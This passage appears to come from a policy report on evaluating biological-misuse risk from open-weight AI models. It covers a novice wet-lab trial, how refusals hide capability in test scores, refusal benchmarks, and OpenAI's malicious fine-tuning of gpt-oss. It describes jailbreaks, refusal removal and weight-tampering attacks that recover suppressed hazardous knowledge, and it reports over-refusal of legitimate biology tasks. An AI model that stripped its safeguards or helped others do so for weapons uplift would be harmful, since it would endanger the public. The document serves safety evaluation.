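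The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The AI group also got further on average, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

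Experts and experienced forecasters had expected a large effect, predicting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. For the main outcome, the data are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. At the upper end, about 17% of AI users would succeed, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. A trial like this could not have confirmed that AI adds less than five percentage points, the limit in the earlier example of a rule-out claim.

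The trial also gave some evidence about which steps are bottlenecks. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Assembling DNA was much harder than growing cells. At first the problem seemed to be a lack of manual skill, since 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials for the task asked for the right ones, but only 12 finished it.

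Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a different explanation in the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. Many people had requested extra materials along with the correct ones and then used the wrong combination. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. These 29 may have been more able than the rest, so the others might not have done as well with the right choices. Still, much of the failure came during planning on a computer, where 2025 models often gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts. They expect that future trials might find more uplift, but this prediction still needs to be tested with novices using the newer models in a laboratory.

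### Applying an old trial to a new open-weight model

The Active Site result would offer some support for releasing a model's weights in late 2026 if the model were no better at biology than those in the trial, its tools were no better, and its users were no more skilled. It offers much less support for releasing a stronger model. VCT scores have risen by about 17 percentage points since o3, one of the models that participants could use. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, as Epoch AI estimated, the strongest of them have probably overtaken every model available to participants in the summer of 2025.

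With the classifiers switched off, the trial resembled the use of an open-weight model more closely than an ordinary test of a hosted model would. However, participants used general-purpose models through ordinary interfaces, without the extra model training and specialised software that someone who downloaded the weights could add. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images can help with troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

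Other features of the trial could have made success easier than for an attacker. The organisers provided a working laboratory and split the process into separate, partly simplified tasks. Real attackers would have to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention, but they could also work for longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can ask better questions and recognise bad advice, so a rule-out claim that covers them needs separate evidence.

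The trial is more useful as a baseline, because it measured how often novices succeed without AI and so lets researchers judge the size of a future effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the trial found that AI made success five times as likely. This is an opinion about a hypothetical result, but it gives developers a rough idea of how laboratory uplift might translate into risk.

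Repeating the trial for every release would be difficult. One of its co-authors writes in a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the study took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The co-author proposes running trials about every six months and using benchmarks in between, but acknowledges that this schedule doesn't work for releases that nobody can reverse. For open weights, the trial has to finish before release, and participants need to use the model in the form an attacker would have, with its refusals removed. Most of the cost is fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place, so a developer could join a planned trial and hold back the weights until the results arrive.

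## Finding out what safeguards hide in a test result

A model that refuses to answer a question gets the same mark as one that doesn't know the answer, unless evaluators count refusals separately. Active Site switched off the safety classifiers for its trial. When SecureBio calculated GPT-6.2 Astra's VCT score, it left out the questions the model refused. An evaluator who tested the public versions of the same models and marked every refusal as a failure might have reported much lower ability. To interpret a score, readers need to know which safeguards were active and how the evaluators treated refusals.

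### Five configurations of one model

Evaluators can test the same model in at least five configurations, listed here from the most protected to the least.

| Configuration | What a score means for a hosted service | What it means for a weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, all safeguards on | What an ordinary user can get from the service on the day of the test | Very little if the score is low, because the filters stay on the operator's servers |
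| Hosted, system-level safeguards off | What a user could get if the filters failed | Roughly what an unmodified download would do, if the operator serves the same weights |
| Weights as shipped | What a user could get from another company that hosts the model without filters | What someone gets by downloading the model and leaving it alone |
| Refusals removed | How much ability the safeguards have to hold back | What a downloader can get from the model's existing knowledge |
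| Further trained for the domain | The worst case if the operator sells fine-tuning or a thief takes the weights | An estimate of what a skilled attacker could achieve, limited by the testers' own effort |

A high score in any row can support a rule-in claim, but a rule-out claim about published weights needs results from the last two rows, where refusals can't explain a low score.

The differences between rows are also informative. Suppose a model scores 10% on a biology test as shipped and 60% with its refusals removed. An operator that only hosts the model learns that its safeguards are blocking a serious capability and that it should spend more on them, while a developer about to publish the weights learns that it would be releasing a model that can score 60%.

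The second and third rows can be hard to tell apart from outside. An evaluator who tests a model through an API usually can't check whether the operator has turned off every filter or is serving exactly the weights it published. Downloading the weights removes that uncertainty, but an evaluator can do this only after release or with the developer's cooperation.

### How refusals lower a score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has 100 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments and that experts average 50%. With its safeguards on, a model refuses 60 questions and answers 40, getting 28 right. The evaluators then remove the refusals and run the test again. The model now answers all 100 and gets 64 right, the same 28 as before plus 36 of the 60 it had refused.

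| Version and scoring | Right answers | Questions counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on, refusals marked wrong | 28 | 100 | 28% |
| Safeguards on, refusals left out | 28 | 40 | 70% |
| Refusals removed | 64 | 100 | 64% |

The model's knowledge of virology is the same in all three rows. A developer who published only the first figure could say that the model performs much worse than the experts, even though the version an attacker would use outperforms them.

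Leaving out the refused questions, as in the second row, gives a closer figure here but isn't a reliable correction, because it works only if the model would do equally well on the questions it refused. In this example the refused questions were harder, so the second figure is too high. If the model had refused mainly questions that textbooks cover well, the figure would have been too low.

Evaluators who can't remove the refusals can still report a range for what the model would have scored without them. Counting every refused question as wrong gives 28%, and counting them all as right gives 88%. The range is always as wide as the refusal rate. A 3% refusal rate therefore leaves little doubt about the score, but a 60% rate leaves so much that the test can hardly support a rule-out claim.

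This happens in real evaluations. After correcting for differences in refusal rates, SecureBio reported that one pre-release model performed about as well as other leading models on ABLE, a test of work with protein-design software. The model refused so often that SecureBio could not analyse the results further.

Even on a harmless proxy test, a model can do badly because its safeguards refuse questions that sound dangerous. Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, gave AI agents 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a biosecurity hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a post about the same benchmark, attributes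 this partly to safeguards that respond more to the wording of a request than to the biology. A harmless task that contains a flagged keyword may trigger a refusal, while a hazard hidden in a protein structure file gets through.

One solution is to measure knowledge and willingness with different questions. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) did this for Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models. They measured knowledge with nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. They took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so they got one even when the model would have refused. They measured willingness with openly dangerous questions, 283 of them on biological weapons, and recorded only whether the model complied.

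Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on the biology questions, which rose from around 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. The safeguards had made the models less willing to help without reducing their knowledge.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply accuracy by compliance to get a rough measure of what a model would actually provide. On this measure, a model with 85% accuracy scores about 0.04 if it complies with 5% of requests and about 0.81 if it complies with 95%. With safeguards on, most of the Llama models stayed below 0.05 whatever their size. With safeguards removed, the score rose with size. A developer who tested each new model only with its safeguards on could have seen little change in the score while the models'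 underlying ability grew. The measure is crude because it assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and the models are now old. But the same basic problem applies to any model that can answer questions that it refuses.

A useful report would therefore give the configuration and date of the test, the refusal rate, and the score both with and without the refused questions. It would also state whether a filter or the model itself refused, because only the model's own refusals come with the weights. Few companies publish this much. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found that companies rarely test a model both with and without its safeguards, and recommends requiring them to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers partly addresses this. According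 to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers that sign the code commit to giving independent evaluators adequate access, for example to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations.

### Two evaluations of GLM-5.2

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and two organisations then reported test results that seem to contradict each other. CAISI, the American government's AI testing body, found that the model refused most malicious hacking requests and some sensitive biology questions, while SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that it refused nothing.

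CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, without adding any filters. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports three findings about refusals:

- GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI used a public jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals.
- On ten tasks that involved developing a working software exploit over many steps, it never refused.
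- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the study, but much more often than the American ones.

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's public API. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks (dual-use work has both legitimate and harmful applications). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

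The choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference. There were no refusals on either CAISI's exploit tasks or SaferAI's hacking tasks, and GLM-5.2 refused hacking requests mainly when the request stated a harmful purpose. Dual-use biology tasks also tend to look like ordinary research. If the model reacts to stated intent, an evaluator can move the refusal rate from near zero to well above half by rephrasing the requests.

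The route of access may also have affected the results. CAISI warns that tests through an API may give different results from its own, especially for safeguards. However, an operator's filters would normally add refusals, and SaferAI found fewer. Scoring also differed. CAISI counted how many responses complied fully with a request, so a partial answer lowers its figure without being a refusal.

Neither evaluation shows how much GLM-5.2 could help with a biological weapon once someone had removed its refusals. CAISI did not test any model with its refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a "lower bound" because they measure misuse through prompting alone. It graded responses to its sensitive biology questions for compliance and detail, not accuracy. For detail, the graders counted the relevant keywords in each response, so a mistaken answer could still score well. GLM-5.2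 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that includes biology. This shows that the model knows a lot of science, but the test doesn't cover the steps in making a weapon.

SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of these tasks, so open refusals can't have lowered its score. The score is therefore better evidence of what the weights can do than most results from a hosted model. But it covers only tasks the model was willing to attempt, and SaferAI didn't train the model further, as an attacker could.

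Differences in configuration also complicate comparisons between models. For its ability tests, CAISI ran the leading American models with their system-level safeguards off (second row of the table of configurations) and GLM-5.2 as shipped (third row). These configurations are reasonably close, but all the models could still refuse. If the American models refused some exploit tasks that GLM-5.2 attempted, CAISI's figures would understate the American models' lead. For the safeguard tests, CAISI turned the American models' filters back on, so those results compare a protected service with an unprotected download. They fairly reflect what users encounter, but they don't show how the models' own refusals compare.

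### What refusal rates can support

SecureBio's *BioTIER* benchmark (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measures refusals across far more models, 52 in total. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts. Models should refuse 398 of them when a member of the public asks, because they concern either catastrophic risks or dual-use research. The other 144 are harmless, although some come close to dangerous topics. The researchers gave each model every prompt ten times, and three AI graders voted on whether each response contained the substance of what the prompt requested. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, while general information that avoided the question counted as a refusal.

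| Model | Weights published? | Dangerous prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 67.2% in May, 52.3% in July |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 45.5% in May, 73.5% in July |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 47.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 5.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate and DeepSeek-V3.1 the lowest. Among open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b had the highest. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, mostly because it refused questions close to the boundary.

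These figures changed between May and July, which matters to anyone citing them. When Marshall and colleagues retested four hosted models with the same prompts and grading, the results for three had moved by 12 to 28 percentage points. Filters on Google's API produced none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals in May but almost all of them in July. If Google had published the weights, the released model would not have included those filters or the refusals they produced. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) similarly attribute differences between providers more to the route of access than to the weights. They compared 19 models, whose refusal rates on identical biology prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

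A refusal rate can therefore support a claim about casual misuse of a hosted service at a particular time. In July 2026, for example, someone who put one of BioTIER's dangerous prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 had about a 5% chance of a substantive answer. This matters because many people who ask a dangerous question will give up after a refusal. The claim doesn't cover people who persist, since Marshall and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, longer conversations or languages other than English.

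An average can also hide a weakness on one topic. One topic, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it. An operator could have an excellent overall rate and still give casual users nearly everything they ask for on that topic.

After a weight release, the refusal rate describes only how the model behaves if a downloader doesn't modify it. Even unmodified, GLM-5.2 answered about two-thirds of the dangerous prompts. A higher refusal rate might deter some casual users at first, but it would deter fewer once somebody posts a version with the refusals removed, as Tse and colleagues expect skilled groups to do.

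A low refusal rate also doesn't show that a model is dangerous. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts in most of its runs, but BioTIER doesn't check whether an answer is right. A small model with little knowledge would score just as badly if it tried to answer everything, and it might help nobody. Marshall and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on access to information, not a measure of uplift. That limit applies only to direct questions put to the models as tested, so altered weights might give someone more.

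### Estimating the ceiling

Evaluators sometimes try to get past refusals with jailbreaks instead of changing the model. This is often the only option with a hosted model, but it is a poor way to measure everything the model can do. One jailbreak may fail where another would have worked, and nobody can try every possible prompt. A jailbreak that works can also make the answer worse. CAISI found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's responses less detailed, so an evaluator who relied on them could have underestimated the model's knowledge even when it complied.

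In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with altering the model directly. They used 65 versions of a small Llama-3 model, each trained to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. They tried to recover that knowledge with five kinds of prompt-based attack and six that changed the model's weights or internal activity. They scored the results on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%.

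One of the most successful suppression methods cut the model's score from 70% to 26%. The best prompt-based attack raised it only to 28%, so an evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack on the model itself raised the score to 66%.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 versions. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with unpublished prompt-based attacks from UK AISI, which most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65. These results also matter for hosted models, because they suggest that altering a model can reveal weaknesses that future jailbreaks might exploit. They apply more directly to open weights, because attackers can alter the model themselves.

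The evidence is limited because all 65 versions came from the same model with 8 billion parameters, and a much larger one may behave differently. Most of the experiments also tested suppressed knowledge rather than refusals, although Che and colleagues got similar results with nine models that differed in their refusal training. Altering the model also doesn't always score higher than prompting it. On the original Llama model, which had no suppressed knowledge to recover, the best prompt-based attack reached 75% and the best alteration 71%. Evaluators should therefore try both and report the higher score.

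Removing safeguards can also damage a model. Dombrowski and colleagues used two approaches, one of which typically lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while the other left them almost unchanged. The damage didn't show up in multiple-choice scores. An evaluator using the more destructive approach might get a low score on a dangerous-ability test and wrongly find it reassuring. Evaluators can check for this by giving the original and altered models the same harmless questions, including some that need long written answers. If the altered model does noticeably worse, its score on the dangerous-ability test is probably too low as well.

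Testing a version of the model with its refusals removed shows only what the model has already learned, even if removing them did not damage its abilities. Someone who has the weights can also train the model on more biology, and evaluators can find out how much that adds to its abilities only by doing the training themselves.

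## Fine-tuning the model to its worst case before release

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to build the most dangerous version of the model a capable attacker could make, a process it calls malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the experiments for OpenAI, point out that Google and Meta had estimated the possible harm of earlier open-weight releases by reporting how often the models refused unsafe prompts, which covers only the models as shipped.

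OpenAI's study is the clearest published attempt by a developer to find out what an attacker could do with a model's weights after release. The company asked whether further training could raise the model to the "High" level in biology or hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. It answered no to both questions and published the weights.

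### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The attacker in the study understands machine learning, has good systems for training models, can collect specialised data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of extra training on a published one.

That description includes most of what a testable rule-out claim needs: an ability ("High"), an actor, a budget and the permitted modifications. It lacks a time span, since OpenAI set no date after which the result would expire.

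The attacker's seven-figure budget is generous. At an assumed $2 an hour, the 2.1 million processor-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. The attacker therefore mainly lacks the expertise and data to build a similar model, and the money for the failed experiments that come before a successful training run. The same budget would pay for far more additional training than a hobbyist could afford.

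OpenAI then played the attacker itself, using the training system behind its own reasoning models. Few criminal or terrorist groups could match that system, so the test was stricter than one with ordinary tools. But real attackers have no deadline, and they may not have to start from the model that OpenAI published. METR, which reviewed the study, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the result. Someone with little money could download the start-up's version and benefit from training they could not have paid for. OpenAI's threat model excluded this scenario.

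### What the training changed

In the first of two stages, OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability on science benchmarks such as GPQA. Keeping that ability mattered as much as removing refusals, because a damaged model would have scored misleadingly low on the biology tests.

In the second stage, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while working on problems and trained it further on public and in-house biology questions. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI created extra training material for that skill. OpenAI ran the tests with the model's reasoning at the highest setting.

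Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models. They used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from the hosted model with jailbreaks.

| OpenAI's internal test | Expert baseline | Tuned gpt-oss compared with experts | Tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-response questions on the stages of a biological threat | 20% | Above | Below |
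| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | Below | One point above |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The free-response score changed most. The version OpenAI planned to release scored 0 because it declined to answer, and the tuned version scored above the experts' 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and web browsing, so the specialised biology training seems to have added less.

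The one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge is too small to mean anything. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card, which covers the version OpenAI released, o3 scores higher, and Zhang cites a gap of 1.2 percentage points in o3's favour. How the models compare with experts on this test also depends on the baseline. No model reached the 80% baseline, which pools the experts' answers, but according to OpenAI, every model in the comparison beat 63%, the score of an individual PhD expert at the 80th percentile.

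SecureBio worked with OpenAI on four more tests, covering dangerous pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the tuned gpt-oss model performed about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. One of these tests has only 70 questions and another 101, so a gap of that size is weak evidence at best. SecureBio also gave the models longer design tasks and had people test them by hand. In this assessment, the tuned model was generally better than DeepSeek's but less reliable and less thorough than o3.

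### From the scores to a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached "High" even after this training. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model, but that the paper doesn't make the final judgement about risk. OpenAI did not publish the reasoning step by step. It seems to run as follows:

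1. The tuned version is at least as capable in biology as anything the assumed attacker could make.
2. If that version could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, the tests would show it.
3. The tuned version does no better overall than o3 and falls short of experts at finding protocol errors.
4. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", so the tuned version is also below "High".
5. Other open-weight models already score nearly as well, so the release adds little risk.

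Only the third of these is something OpenAI measured. The others are assumptions or inferences, and some are much better supported than others.

#### Whether this was really the worst case

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why a determined attacker might do better than they did. Their training data was fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. They gave the model only basic tools, such as a web browser, while other researchers have improved results with software that tracks progress and divides a job among several AI agents. Many harmful abilities also depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the original training data and roughly halved some of the other biology data, and an attacker could try to teach the model what was left out.

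Because of these gaps, the true ceiling is probably higher than the measured one, but the study gives little indication of how much higher. OpenAI did try asking the model each question many times and taking the most common answer, but this didn't raise the score on the tacit knowledge test, the only biology test for which it published the result. A more informative check would have been to train one copy on half of the biology data and another on all of it. If the second copy had scored no higher, this would have been some evidence that more data of the same kind wouldn't help. If it had scored clearly higher, its score would have been only a lower bound on the true ceiling.

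OpenAI's parallel experiments on hacking show why a small gain from fine-tuning is hard to interpret. The tuned model scored only slightly better than the original on professional-level hacking challenges, and the difference was within the margin of error. The original had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped the tuned model make progress only 4% of the time. The researchers traced most of the model's failures to general weaknesses: it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. More training on hacking problems did little to fix these weaknesses, but better software around the model might do more. So when fine-tuning barely raises a score, the model may be close to its limit, or the testers may have trained the wrong skill.

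Repeated attempts are also easier to check in hacking than in biology. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone working privately on a copy of the target software might manage that, because a computer can check each attempt immediately. A novice with 367 different explanations for a failed experiment would have to test them in a laboratory, which takes time and materials. A model's accuracy on its first few answers therefore matters more in biology, and there is less reason to worry about repeated sampling there.

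#### Whether the tests would reveal the danger

The free-response questions were the only ones the released model refused in large numbers, and they come closest to an openly malicious request. They are also the test where the tuned model beat the expert baseline. The reassuring results come mainly from ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, which ask what went wrong in ordinary laboratory work.

Those results are fairly solid as measurements. On ProtocolQA, the models scored below both the 54% baseline and the median expert's 42%, and OpenAI checked that the model wasn't refusing any of the questions. The models also scored below the experts on TroubleshootingBench. But the tests are small. On the 108 questions in OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, a model that scored 40% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

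It is less clear that failing these tests rules out "High", which concerns help for novices, because neither test has a novice baseline. On TroubleshootingBench, an expert at the 80th percentile solved only 36.4% of the problems, so a model could score well below that and still know far more about failed experiments than a beginner does. And if the scientists at SecureBio are right that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, being unable to diagnose unusual failures may not stop an attacker.

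OpenAI also mentions that gpt-oss handles only text, which limits its use in a laboratory, where people often need help with something they can see. This is a real obstacle, but a smaller one for someone who can have another AI model describe images.

#### Whether o3 is a good yardstick

The argument depends mostly on the comparison with o3, which is also the step outsiders are least able to check. METR describes o3 as close to OpenAI's "High" threshold and reports that it exceeded the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. A model slightly weaker than o3 might therefore be well below "High" or only just below it. OpenAI has not published the scores that would count as "High", so outsiders cannot measure the distance.

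Less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which it treated as "High" in biology. Wallace and colleagues mention this but compare gpt-oss with o3, a closed-weight model below the "High" threshold. Running the same tests in the same way on ChatGPT agent would have provided something like the positive control that Kaur recommends. If ChatGPT agent had scored far above the tuned gpt-oss, readers would have had a reason to think that the tests could distinguish a "High" model from a weaker one. If the scores had been close, the case for release would have looked much weaker. The control would have been imperfect, because OpenAI's "High" designation was itself a judgement, but it would still have been more informative than o3.

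Using o3 as the standard for gpt-oss also applies a judgement made about a reversible release to an irreversible one. If OpenAI had later found that it had underestimated o3, it could have added filters or withdrawn the model, but it could not have recalled gpt-oss. This is a reason to require an open-weight model to score clearly below the model it is compared with. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3.

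#### Whether the rivals had a fair test

OpenAI did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and in its internal tests it gave them no web browsing. It got past their refusals with jailbreak prompts, which can lower the quality of the answers. These differences probably made the competing models look weaker than they would be if an attacker used them.

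This flaw strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. The tuned gpt-oss had training that its rivals lacked, yet it only matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge. It was slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA, and the test could not separate it from any of the three rivals on the free-response questions. Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where even the untuned version did significantly better than the others. With the same training, the rivals would probably have caught up further, and the release would have added even less to what was already available.

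But test scores may not capture everything that makes one model more useful to an attacker than another. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that how easily a model can be fine-tuned and how often it invents facts might also matter. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger than gpt-oss-120b. A model that performs no better than its rivals but is much cheaper to run and retrain could still give more people the same ability.

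#### How far the argument gets

The study makes a good case that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already get in August 2025, at least in the abilities that OpenAI tested. Comparing models on the same tests is enough to support that claim, and the main bias in the comparison works against OpenAI. The case that the model was below the "High" threshold is weaker, because it depends on the tests measuring help for novices and on o3 being safely below the threshold. The published evidence establishes neither.

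Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, since a series of releases could reach dangerous levels in small steps without any one of them standing out. They also describe their results as noisy. Yet the final claim in their abstract has become more confident. In the 2025 version, they write that the results contributed to the decision to release. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they write that the results led them to believe that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. The experiments measured test scores, and inferring harm from those scores requires further assumptions about who would use the model and what other obstacles they would face.

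### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, to criticise the method. They received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour question session with the researchers. The results in that draft came from a trial of the method on o4-mini, an existing closed model. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss, taking the reviewers' comments into account.

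The reviewers made 22 recommendations in total. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent. METR submitted 17 recommendations and considered 6 of them highly urgent. OpenAI counts 9 of METR's 17 as adopted, while the figures in METR's summary add up to 8. METR believes that OpenAI at least partly addressed all 6 highly urgent ones.

Several of these changes improved the evidence on protocol errors, which METR considered especially important because ProtocolQA was the only test on which o3 had not passed the experts. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added the training material on protocol errors after METR asked for practice closer to what the test measures, and it added TroubleshootingBench so that the conclusion no longer depended on a single test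 made from published protocols. The model still fell short after the review had made the attack stronger and the measurement more reliable.

OpenAI also explained why it had turned down three urgent recommendations:

- One was to let the model make several attempts and keep the best in every evaluation. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little from repeating it everywhere.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for "High", because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provided a safety signal that it couldn't get elsewhere and that removing it would leave a major gap.
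- The last was to calculate how much an attacker could gain by using a closed model wherever it was willing to answer and an open one for the rest. OpenAI expected to learn little from this, because closed models rarely refused its harmless proxy tasks.

The disagreement about ProtocolQA shows that a model's rating can depend on which tests are included. Because o3 had outperformed the experts on the other three evaluations, a rule that left out ProtocolQA might have rated o3 "High", along with any model that matched it. Keeping the test made sense if troubleshooting really is a bottleneck for novices; otherwise, one imperfect test kept the rating below "High".

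METR's main unresolved concern was the thresholds for calling a model "High". It had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed, and for the reasoning behind them. OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process" that also considers threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them, and it has never published them.

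OpenAI may well have had good thresholds and followed them, but setting a threshold in advance reassures outsiders only if they can see it. Otherwise, they can't tell whether any result would have led OpenAI to withhold the model, or how narrowly the tuned model passed. It is reasonable to keep some of the content of biology tests secret, but publishing the pass mark would help an attacker very little if the questions stayed secret. METR suggests a workable compromise, in which the developer updates its thresholds regularly and shows outside reviewers the current ones before each evaluation that uses them.

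OpenAI limited the review to recommendations for drawing out dangerous abilities or adding evaluations, and it had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This ruled out a trial with novices, for example. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. So a developer can cite such a review as support for its method, but not for its decision to release the weights.

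METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It reports that this didn't change its conclusions, but it made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft because the company treats drafts as confidential. The comparison concerned OpenAI's response to the request for clear thresholds, the subject METR was least satisfied with. METR disclosed the edit, so readers at least know what the missing comparison was about.

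### Whether anyone has repeated the study

As of early December 2026, no other developer appears to have published a comparable study of its own general-purpose model, though some may have run one privately. A private study can inform the developer's decision, but nobody else can judge how hard the developer tried or how it interpreted the results.

The idea has since gained support. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, treat worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release. They add that a developer has to consider a range of variants, because people who download a model can compress it, merge it with other models or edit its weights directly. OpenAI built two variants for biology, one with its refusals removed and one that also had the extra training. These are sensible choices for estimating a ceiling, but they don't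 rule out a modification that would go further.

OpenAI has also released the weights of its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which it built on gpt-oss to sort text according to a policy that the user supplies. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes safety tests of how these models behave in chat, in case people use them that way. These tests cover the model as shipped, so they can't replace malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI could reasonably rely on the earlier study to some extent, since an attacker who wanted a capable model could start from the original gpt-oss.

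Outside researchers have done related work on models that were already public. For example, Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama and Qwen models but didn't train them to be better at biology.

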